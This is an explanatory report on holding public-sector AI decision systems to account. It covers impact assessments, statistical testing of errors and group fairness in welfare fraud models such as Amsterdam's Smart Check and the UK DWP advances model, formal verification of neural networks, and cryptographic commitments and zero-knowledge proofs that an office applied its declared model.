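A committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, adopted the HUDERIA impact assessment method for AI systems in November 2024. The assessment team first analyses the context to decide whether the system needs a closer look. It then consults the people the system could affect, rates each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could reverse it, and draws up a plan to reduce the harms. HUDERIA focuses more on affected people than a scored questionnaire does, but it is not binding either.

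| Method | Who fills it in | Who sees it | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | The department | The public | Missing publication, peer review or approval, but no score by itself |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer | The market surveillance authority, and the public in summary | Enforcement by the authority, but it does not approve assessments in advance |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation | Whomever the organisation chooses | The organisation's own management |
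| HUDERIA | The project team, after consulting affected people | The organisation or national law decides | The organisation, or a state that makes the method binding |

In all four, the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment, and a bad result does not automatically end the project. Even the highest Canadian score leads to stricter duties, not a refusal. A Robodebt official could have completed any of these assessments, recorded the lawyers' warning and carried on. Publication would have made that much harder, because welfare lawyers would have read the warning years before the courts ruled on the scheme.

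### Does self-assessment find only what its author looks for?

An office that wants a system has reasons not to look hard for the system's faults. The South African case is the clearest example, if Twala's conclusion about the government's motives survives the appeal. An agency that wants fewer recipients has little reason to look for eligible people it has rejected.

Completed assessments give the critics some support. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning tool that helps prioritise work on employment insurance claims. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the tool had a raw score of 30, which placed it at level I, where neither peer review nor notice to clients is required. The score may well be right, because prioritising files is less risky than refusing claims. But the department's own answers determined whether independent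 experts had to check those answers. A department that underestimates its risks enough to reach level I therefore also avoids the review most likely to correct the error.

Canada consulted more than 30 groups about its directive in 2022. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* lists their requests for stronger oversight and for better assessments that are easier to find. These requests reflect the opinions of people who know the process, but they don't show how many vulnerabilities the assessments missed. A stronger study would compare completed assessments with the faults later found in the same systems.

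Defenders can reply that a fixed list of questions makes the people writing an assessment check things they otherwise would not. An agency that had to state the age of its unemployment data would have had to write "one to two years", and anyone could then have asked how many people change jobs in that time. A false answer is useful too, because a claimant's lawyer can use a published statement against the office that made it. Officials who might ignore a colleague's doubts may be more careful with a form that has their name on it. Canada considered going further. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* contains a proposal that would require the senior official responsible to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive, and the department to submit it before the system goes live.

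The reply is convincing for weaknesses that somebody already knows about or could discover by asking, such as the Australian averaging, the Dutch use of nationality and the South African ban on new evidence. But asking works only if someone outside the project reads the answers, so peer review should not depend on the score. Reviewing a random selection of level I assessments would close that gap at little cost.

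The critics are right about weaknesses that nobody suspects. The benefits office could answer all 106 Canadian questions honestly and never learn that its model rates people who file at night as less trustworthy. None of its staff chose that rule, and it isn't in any document an assessor could read. Someone has to run the model on many claims and compare the results to find it.

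## Testing outputs for errors, instability and unequal treatment

To find out whether its model is more likely to flag claims filed at night, the benefits office could take 500 past claims and score each one twice, once with a filing time of 2 p.m. and once with 2 a.m. If the scores differ, the filing time affects them. The tester doesn't need to know which claims contain errors for this test, but would need to know that to measure how often the model is wrong.

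### Reference sets and samples

A reference set is a collection of cases whose right answers the tester has established without relying on the system. At the benefits office, two caseworkers could each check a claim against payslips and bank statements without seeing the system's flag or each other's result, and a third could settle their disagreements. If the first two disagree on 8% of claims, the difference between a model that is 93% accurate and one that is 95% accurate means little.

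Past decisions are an easier source of answers to test against, but they contain the mistakes of the people who made them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its own earlier admission decisions as examples. The staff had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. A test against more of the same decisions would have counted its biased results as correct.

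Careful checkers can also disagree about what kind of error they have found. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates fraud and error by checking samples of claims, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). If a claimant fails to declare another benefit that the department pays, the department may record a claimant error, but the auditors consider it an official error because the department already has the information. Such cases cost £62 million in 2025-26. A model trained on the department's labels would learn to flag these claimants, even though the auditors would attribute the errors to the department's own record-keeping.

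The office must next decide which cases to check. Its reviewers already look at the 1,000 flagged claims each month, but the detection rate also depends on the errors among the 9,000 claims that the model passed. Only 200 of those claims contain an error, so a random sample of 450 would include about 10. Scaling up from the sample gives the correct total of 200, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to 360, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. At 36 minutes each, the 450 checks would take 270 hours, nearly half of the reviewers' monthly hours.

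A tester can learn more in the same time by sampling rare or suspicious cases more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. In the experiment with questions to British prime ministers, Yorke drew 1,200 questions from a collection of 9,061. Some topics made up less than 1% of the collection, so Yorke took 60 questions from each of 19 topics, 45 on foreign trade and all 15 on culture. Culture's share of the sample was more than seven times its share of the collection, and Yorke weighted the questions to correct for this when estimating how common each topic was.

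### Setting the pass mark first

The tester should write down the measure, the sample and the pass mark before seeing any results. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but it lets them choose both. Under a British government testing framework that Yorke examined, for example, reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The benefits office's model would pass on a sample of all claims, 91% of which it classifies correctly, but would fail badly on a sample of its flags, of which 30% are right.

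A tester who chooses which questions to count after seeing the results can raise the score without changing any labels. Yorke's main set-up matched the human coders' labels on 69.6% of all the questions, but on 79.0% of the 908 questions that all eight set-ups had labelled alike. An office with a pass mark of 75% could turn a fail into a pass by declaring the other questions unclear and dropping them.

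### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a tester runs n randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. The true failure rate is then below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

To see why, let the failure rate be p. The chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

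If the office checks 300 random claims and finds that the system attached the right payroll record to every one, it can conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. Up to 100 claims a month could still have someone else's earnings on them. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the office would have to check 3,000 claims without finding a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

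The rule applies only to random draws from the cases that the system will handle, so 300 examples that a supplier picked for a demonstration prove very little. The limit is also much looser for small subgroups. If 20 of the 300 claims came in at night, the limit for night claims is about 15%. No sample can show that the system works on every input, which would take a proof.

### Do language models give the same answer twice?

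A language model may give the same file different scores on different runs, whereas a conventional risk model normally gives it the same score. A language model's answers also depend on how the office words its instructions. Yorke's eight set-ups of GPT-4o differed in their instructions. For instance, one left out the worked examples, another asked the model to reason step by step, and another told it which historical period the questions came from.

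The set-ups' accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet they disagreed on 24.3% of the questions, and on 17.9% some set-ups matched the human coding while others did not. If someone's case depended on one of these labels, the outcome could change with the choice of set-up, even though the accuracy figures gave no reason to prefer one over another.

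Yorke also ran the main set-up five times without changing anything, with the randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels. If a language model sorting 10,000 letters for the benefits office were equally unstable, a second run would sort about 278 of them differently. Yorke ran these repeats about five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model in the meantime may explain part of the larger disagreement between set-ups.

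A label can be wrong even when several set-ups agree on it. All eight set-ups gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had given another, which is 21% of the unanimous labels. If each set-up had been wrong 30% of the time independently of the others, all eight would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,199 questions with a full set of labels. The set-ups share their errors because they share a model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between eight people would be. They did especially badly on questions about public lands, where 440 of 480 labels differed from the coders' and most of those were international affairs or government operations.

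The coders can also be wrong. In 2006 an MP asked about support for women facing violence from their partners and mentioned a refuge in financial crisis. The coders and five of the set-ups filed the question under law and crime, while three set-ups chose social welfare. Both labels are defensible, so some of the measured error comes from the requirement to choose just one.

The rule that sends outputs to human review also needs testing. Yorke's threshold of 0.99 flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up. In the main set-up it flagged 36.0%, and accuracy among the remaining outputs was 83.6%, so the scores helped pick out errors. In the step-by-step set-up it flagged 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. An office can check its own rule by measuring the accuracy of the outputs that nobody will review.

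GPT-4o is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better on all of this. But offices keep tools for years, and Open Rights Group identified GPT-4o as the model used for the Home Office's asylum summaries.

### Unequal error rates in the benefits office

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose group A files 8,000 of the benefits office's 10,000 claims, 300 of which contain errors, and group B files the other 2,000, 200 of which contain errors. In both groups, the model has 30% precision and a 60% detection rate.

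| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims with an error | 300 | 200 |
| Errors flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Correct claims flagged | 420 | 280 |
| All correct claims | 7,700 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 15.6% |

The model is nearly three times as likely to flag a correct claim from group B as one from group A. The gap arises because group B's claims contain errors more often, and it can occur even if the model doesn't use group membership.

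Let p be the share of a group's claims that contain an error, PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value) and TPR the detection rate (true positive rate). In a group with N claims:

1. pN claims contain an error, and the model flags TPR × pN of them.
2. Each right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 30% precision, that is seven wrong flags for every three right ones.
3. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
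4. Dividing by the (1 − p)N correct claims gives the false positive rate, FPR.

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 300/7,700 × 70/30 × 0.6 = 5.5%, and for group B it is 200/1,800 × 70/30 × 0.6 = 15.6%. Only the first factor differs between the groups. As long as it does, no model can have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both groups, unless it makes no wrong flags or catches no errors.

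The office could close the gap by catching fewer of group B's errors. At the same precision, the group's false positive rate would fall to 5.5% if the model caught 42 of the group's errors (21%) instead of 120. In practice, the office would raise the threshold for group B, which would probably improve precision, so fewer detections would be lost. But then the probability that a flagged claim contained an error would depend on the claimant's group.

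### Why the measure is a policy decision

A manager who wants flags to be equally reliable for both groups will ask for equal precision, while a claimant with a correct claim will care about equal false positive rates. Both are asking for equal treatment, but the formula shows that the office can't fully satisfy both. The choice depends on what a wrong flag does to people. A higher false positive rate in group B may be tolerable in return for catching more errors if a wrong flag delays a claim by a day, but it is much harder to justify if wrong flags lead to evictions.

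The AI Act mentions discriminatory effects and unfair bias but does not specify how to measure them, as Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. The office must therefore choose a measure unless a legislature does so first. If the office waits until it has the results, it can pick a measure that makes its model look fair.

The error rates of 300 in 8,000 and 200 in 2,000 may also be unreliable. They come from earlier checks, and if the office has always examined group B more thoroughly, it will have found a larger share of that group's errors. Checking a random sample from each group would show how much of the difference is real.

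### What testing toolkits can compute

Once a tester has a reference set, software can produce the group rates in seconds. Fairness libraries such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT) compare a model's outputs with the right answers in each group. LiFT also compares the groups in the training data. It checks whether a gap could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often a gap of that size still appears.

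The names of fairness measures can be misleading. Teodorescu and colleagues, who propose a public fairness dashboard, define "equalized odds" as equal true positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. The second condition is redundant because the two rates always add up to 100%. The usual definition combines the true positive rate with the false positive rate. If groups A and B each had a true positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of 40%, a dashboard built on the mistaken definition would report that the benefits office treats them equally, even if their false positive rates differed. Asking for a measure's numerator and denominator is safer than relying on its name.

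AI Verify is an open-source toolkit that began at Singapore's digital regulator. It combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist on how the organisation manages its system. The technical tests are mainly for conventional models that classify cases or predict numbers, while a related toolkit, Project Moonshot, covers language models. AI Verify sets no ethical standard, so it can report figures such as 5.5% and 15.6% but not whether the difference between them is acceptable.

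The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is an open-source framework for testing language models and agents. The tester supplies questions with target answers, a procedure for getting the model to respond and a rule for scoring the responses. Inspect runs the test as many times as the tester chooses, logs every exchange and reports accuracy with a margin of error. An office could use it to repeat Yorke's experiment on its own letters. Inspect can also use a second language model to score the responses, but the two models may make the same mistakes, as Yorke's set-ups did.

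These tools cannot supply the right answers or a claimant's ethnicity if nobody recorded them, and they do not measure what a reviewer does with a flag. Testing combinations of characteristics also quickly leaves too little data in each group. Seven characteristics with two values each divide claimants into 128 groups. The office's 10,000 claims would leave an average of 78 per group, about four of them with an error, far too few to estimate a detection rate.

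### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair welfare model. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, which would decide which welfare applications went to investigators, who can demand bank statements and make unannounced home visits. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

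The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

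The results for the first model show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The measures conflict because the two groups in the data were labeled as deserving investigation at different rates, which the figures imply were about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

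Amsterdam chose the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff re-examine the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women more often than men.

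To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and faulty applications in the training data, and the retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often.

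The correction had the side effect of widening both the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and the existing gap between parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong. The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together.

In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was supposed to send fewer people to investigators and find more faulty applications among them. Instead it sent more, and its flags were no more reliable than the caseworkers'. The bias also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men.

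Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The extra flags suggest that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but a low threshold doesn't explain the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have played a part. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% gap would mean about 26 more women than men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in twelve even if the model treated both sexes alike.

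The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot in November 2023. Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called on the city to drop the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected.

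Both have a point, but the decision to stop seems right, since the model offered no gain in accuracy to offset its risks. The best argument for the exercise is that the live pilot exposed faults that the earlier tests had missed. The public may not know about these faults, because the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

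### The British benefits department's models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions kept using its model for Universal Credit advances. An internal analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how the model selected requests (Computer Weekly, *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). The charity Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. A parliamentary committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department promised to publish its work on bias (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

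The Department for Work and Pensions published an assessment in July 2025, covering the year to March 2025. It used one ratio to compare how often the model flagged requests from two groups, and another to compare how often an official then refused the flagged requests. The department counts a flag as correct if the official refused the request.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag correct |
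|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times as often | 0.97 times as often |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department treats a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. It is satisfied if both ratios move in the same direction, because the model then flags a group more often where it also finds more fraud. This was true for the youngest claimants but not for older claimants or non-UK nationals. The department judged that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, but decided to retrain the model.

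The assessment contains no false positive rates, but the two ratios are enough for a rough version of Amsterdam's measure. If officials refuse a share π of the flagged requests from UK nationals, then non-UK nationals are wrongly flagged, as a share of their whole group,

2.27 × (1 − 0.97π)/(1 − π)

times as often. This comes to 2.3 if π is 30%, and it cannot be lower than 2.27 whatever π is. Amsterdam's first model had a ratio of about 1.3 between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants, and the city considered that unacceptable. For people aged 55 to 65, the British ratio is at least 2.8.

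The two cases are not equivalent, because an honest British claimant typically waits a day longer, which is much milder than a home visit. Fraudsters also lie about their circumstances, so some requests recorded as coming from non-UK nationals may have come from UK nationals. Still, "minimal concerns" is hard to reconcile with these ratios, especially since the department did not publish the rate that matters most to honest claimants.

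It could probably estimate false positive rates by age and nationality, because its random control group includes requests that the model rated low-risk. Officials' decisions on these and on the flagged requests are enough for the estimate, given the right weights.

IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, took no further action after DWP assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. The assurance and the ratio of 2.27 can both be accurate, because other characteristics can act as proxies for nationality. Smart Check did not use nationality either, but its first version still flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones.

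Among protected characteristics, the department calculated a ratio only for age. It left out sex, race and disability because fewer than 70% of the flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Low response rates are a good reason not to publish an unreliable figure, but a poor reason to conclude that there is little to worry about.

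The model's benefits are modest too. Trendall quotes the department's most senior official telling Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. The department did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost.

Outsiders still struggle to get figures. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates for any group and said the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model is consistent with that statement because it sends requests to an official who approves or declines them.

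The department has also piloted models for Universal Credit claims involving couples living together, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal analyses found disparities in pilot tools as well.

In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)). In 2024-25, 20% of the claims reviewed were incorrect, so officials questioned four people with correct claims for each person with an incorrect one. A better model could spare many of them. To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a rate of 25% from the existing 20%, the department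 would need to review about 1,100 claims selected by the model and another 1,100 selected the old way. Comparing how often the model wrongly selects people from different groups would require even more claims, and a record of each claimant's group.

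## Mathematical and cryptographic proofs about AI decisions

Testing a model on a few thousand claims can show how often it goes wrong, but it cannot rule out faults in untested cases. An office can instead prove some statements about a decision system. A proof about the model covers every input in a range. It could show, for example, that the filing time never changes a score by more than a hundredth. A proof about a decision shows that the approved model produced it. An office needs both kinds of proof, because it could use a fair model for all but one claimant, or use a biased model for everyone.

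### Proving a property for every input

Neural-network verification is the field that produces proofs about models. Many neural networks are built from a simple step, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The following toy network has two such steps and two inputs, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- score = h2 − h1

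Suppose x1 stands for the claimant's rent and x2 for a recent change in earnings, and the benefits office flags any claim that scores 0.7 or more. The office wants to prove that it never flags a claim with x1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3.

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and so does h1.
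2. x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and so does h2.
3. The score is therefore at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Since 0.8 is above 0.7, the method fails to prove the statement, even though the statement is true. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 are positive throughout the range, so the score equals (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which never exceeds 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives the higher bound because it treats h1 and h2 as independent, although they share an input. The value of h2 reaches 0.9 only when x1 is 0.6, and h1 falls to 0.1 only when x1 is 0.4, so both cannot happen at once.

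One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Since max(0, a) is always at least a, h1 is at least x1 − x2. Subtracting this from h2 cancels x1 and leaves a bound of 2·x2, or 0.6. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a method called CROWN that does this for whole networks. It encloses each max step between two straight lines and traces the result back to the original inputs.

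Another remedy is to split the range and bound each part separately. If the office cuts the x1 range in half, the interval bound in each half is exactly 0.7, just too high for a proof. If it cuts the range into quarters, the bound is 0.65, which is low enough. Cutting only the x2 range would never work, because the part containing x2 = 0.3 keeps its bound of 0.8 however narrow it gets. Much of the skill in building a verifier is therefore in choosing what to split. Leading tools combine both remedies, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that one of them can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

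A verifier can also split a problem into cases by whether each max step returns zero. If x1 could be as low as 0.2, x1 − x2 might be negative. If x1 − x2 is positive, the score is 2·x2 as before. Otherwise, h1 is zero and the score is x1 + x2, which is also at most 0.6 because x1 is no larger than x2. The number of cases doubles with each uncertain step, so ten steps produce 1,024 cases and 300 produce more than 10^90.

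### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false statement as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample (an input that makes the statement false). Interval arithmetic on its own is sound but incomplete, since it may return "unknown". Splitting the problem into cases can make it complete, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for networks made of max steps, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

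A verifier based on a sound method can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Eight tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems and had one such failure. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and had no such failures.

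Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A tool's report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and the organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check. Until then, an auditor who distrusts the office's verifier could run a second one built by a different team.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

Aircraft collision avoidance became the standard test case for these methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the original design looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 GB of memory. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports that the agency was exploring 45 small neural networks as an alternative, each with five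 inputs and 300 hidden units. The networks saved memory, but engineers could no longer read the advice for each situation from a table, so they needed proofs that covered whole ranges of situations.

Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, which produced 186 problems. In the early work, a problem could take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, each a concrete situation that engineers can inspect.

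Verifiers now also handle much larger networks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports complete verification runs on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The largest network in the competition had 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about it. But each statement concerned small changes to one picture, so its proof does not cover other pictures. The collision-avoidance proofs, by contrast, cover continuous ranges of positions and speeds.

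A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In a harder set of tests on six image networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The competition's benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet the winner proved only 123 of its 200 statements. A lower-ranked tool reported proofs for all 200, but it had given wrong answers on other problems, and the benchmark contained too few false statements to expose unsound proofs.

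Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units need about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any bounds. Language models with billions of parameters are far too large for these methods. These methods can easily handle a conventional risk model with a few dozen inputs, so the benefits office's main difficulty would be deciding what to prove.

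### Which legal duties can be written as properties

Ladner and colleagues describe several forms of property that verifiers can handle. A predictor of how long aircraft parts will last, for example, had to give stable results when its sensor readings changed slightly, to move in the right direction when a reading rose, and to stay within an expected range under given conditions. A new version of the field's specification language can also express properties that compare several runs of the same network. The benefits office could translate some of its duties into these forms:

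| Duty | Property to prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat people differently because of their sex | Two claims that differ only in sex always get the same score | Other inputs, such as part-time work, may stand in for sex |
| Respect an exemption for pensioners | The model never flags a claimant over 67 for missing job applications | Whether the recorded age is right |
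| Do not penalise cooperation | An extra payslip never raises the score | Whether staff recorded the payslip |
| Ignore trivial differences | A €1 change in rent never moves the score by more than 0.01 | Whether 0.01 is small enough |

The last property limits how much the score changes. The more obvious property, that €1 of rent never changes whether the model flags a claim, would almost always be false, because any score that varies smoothly with rent crosses the threshold somewhere, and a tiny change in rent can get a claim just below the threshold flagged.

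If a model has no input for sex, reading the list of inputs is enough to check the first row. Verification is more useful for inputs the model does have. The office's model scores claims higher when people file at night, so a verifier used to check that filing time makes no difference would return two claims that differ only in the hour of filing but have different scores. A test on 500 past claims would probably find this effect too, but could easily miss it if it occurred only for one rare combination of rent and family size.

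A proof about a model alone cannot establish equal false positive rates, because those rates also depend on who applies and which claims contain errors. They have to be measured with statistical tests. No formula captures whether a check is proportionate or whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful. A legislature could replace "proportionate" or "meaningful" with a numerical threshold, but a proof would then show only that the system met the threshold.

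Proofs about networks that process language have another limitation, because they cover numerical representations of sentences rather than the sentences themselves. Two networks in the competition classified sentences, including questions about whether a user is talking to a machine. EU law requires chatbots to disclose this, and the benchmark's designers want formal guarantees that they do so accurately. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier then had to prove that the network classified every point in the box correctly. Of 1,080 such statements, 418 were true and 662 were false. Even after a successful proof, a new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence that someone would write.

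### Committing to a rule without publishing it

The cryptographic commitment with which the benefits office can fix its rule in advance relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and it should be practically impossible to construct a second file with the same one. The procedure has three steps:

1. The office puts the model, the threshold and all the settings into one file and adds a long random number.
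2. It publishes the file's fingerprint before it receives the first claim.
3. If an auditor later asks for the file, the office hands it over, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who knew everything except the threshold could try the hundred values from 0.00 to 0.99 and see which one produced the published fingerprint.

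A commitment shows that the rule existed before the claims arrived, but not that the office followed it. An auditor with access to the file can check this by rerunning past claims. The claimant is not allowed to see the file, so they need a different kind of evidence.

### Proving that the office applied the rule

A zero-knowledge proof can give the claimant that evidence while the model stays secret. The statement to prove is: "the model with the published fingerprint, given this claim, produces this score". Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for such proofs and designed it around a lender that must show an auditor that its credit scores came from an approved model. The benefits office could use the same steps:

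1. It rewrites the model as a long list of additions and multiplications. Steps such as max(0, x) do not fit this form, so it handles them with a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
2. It generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them, and publishes the second.
3. For each claim, it runs the calculation with the secret weights and produces a proof.
4. The claimant's adviser checks the proof against the fingerprint, the claim data and the score.

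The adviser checks the calculation without repeating it. The software encodes the calculation's intermediate results in a polynomial, a formula like 3x² + 2x + 1 but with perhaps a million terms. If any step is wrong, this polynomial differs from a correct one at nearly every point, so checking a few random points exposes the error. Two different polynomials of that length agree at fewer than a million points, and the software chooses from about 10^76.

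Scaramuzza and colleagues timed such proofs on a desktop computer. A credit model with 7,800 parameters scored a case in about seven millionths of a second. Proving that score took 0.74 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long, and checking the proof took 0.15 seconds. For a model of that size, generating proofs for the office's 10,000 monthly claims would take about two hours of computing, which would cost very little.

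The results for larger models are less certain. The framework also produced proofs for five image networks with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, each in about 7.8 seconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute the similar times to the software, which padded all five calculations to the same length. But they ran each network only once, and the underlying computation varied thirtyfold, so the measurement needs to be repeated before it is used for budgeting.

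An operator with a heavy workload could prove only a random sample of its decisions. If someone used a different model for 50 of 10,000 claims, a 1% sample would have about a 40% chance of exposing this, and a 10% sample more than a 99% chance. The operator must commit to all the results before it learns which ones the auditor will choose.

The proof applies to a rounded copy of the model, and the rounding can change a result by up to 0.1%. With a threshold of 0.7, a claim scoring 0.6995 in the original model might score 0.7001 in the copy. The office can avoid disputes by making the rounded copy its official model. If it also wants to prove properties such as those in the table above, it should verify them on that copy, so both kinds of proof refer to the same fingerprint.

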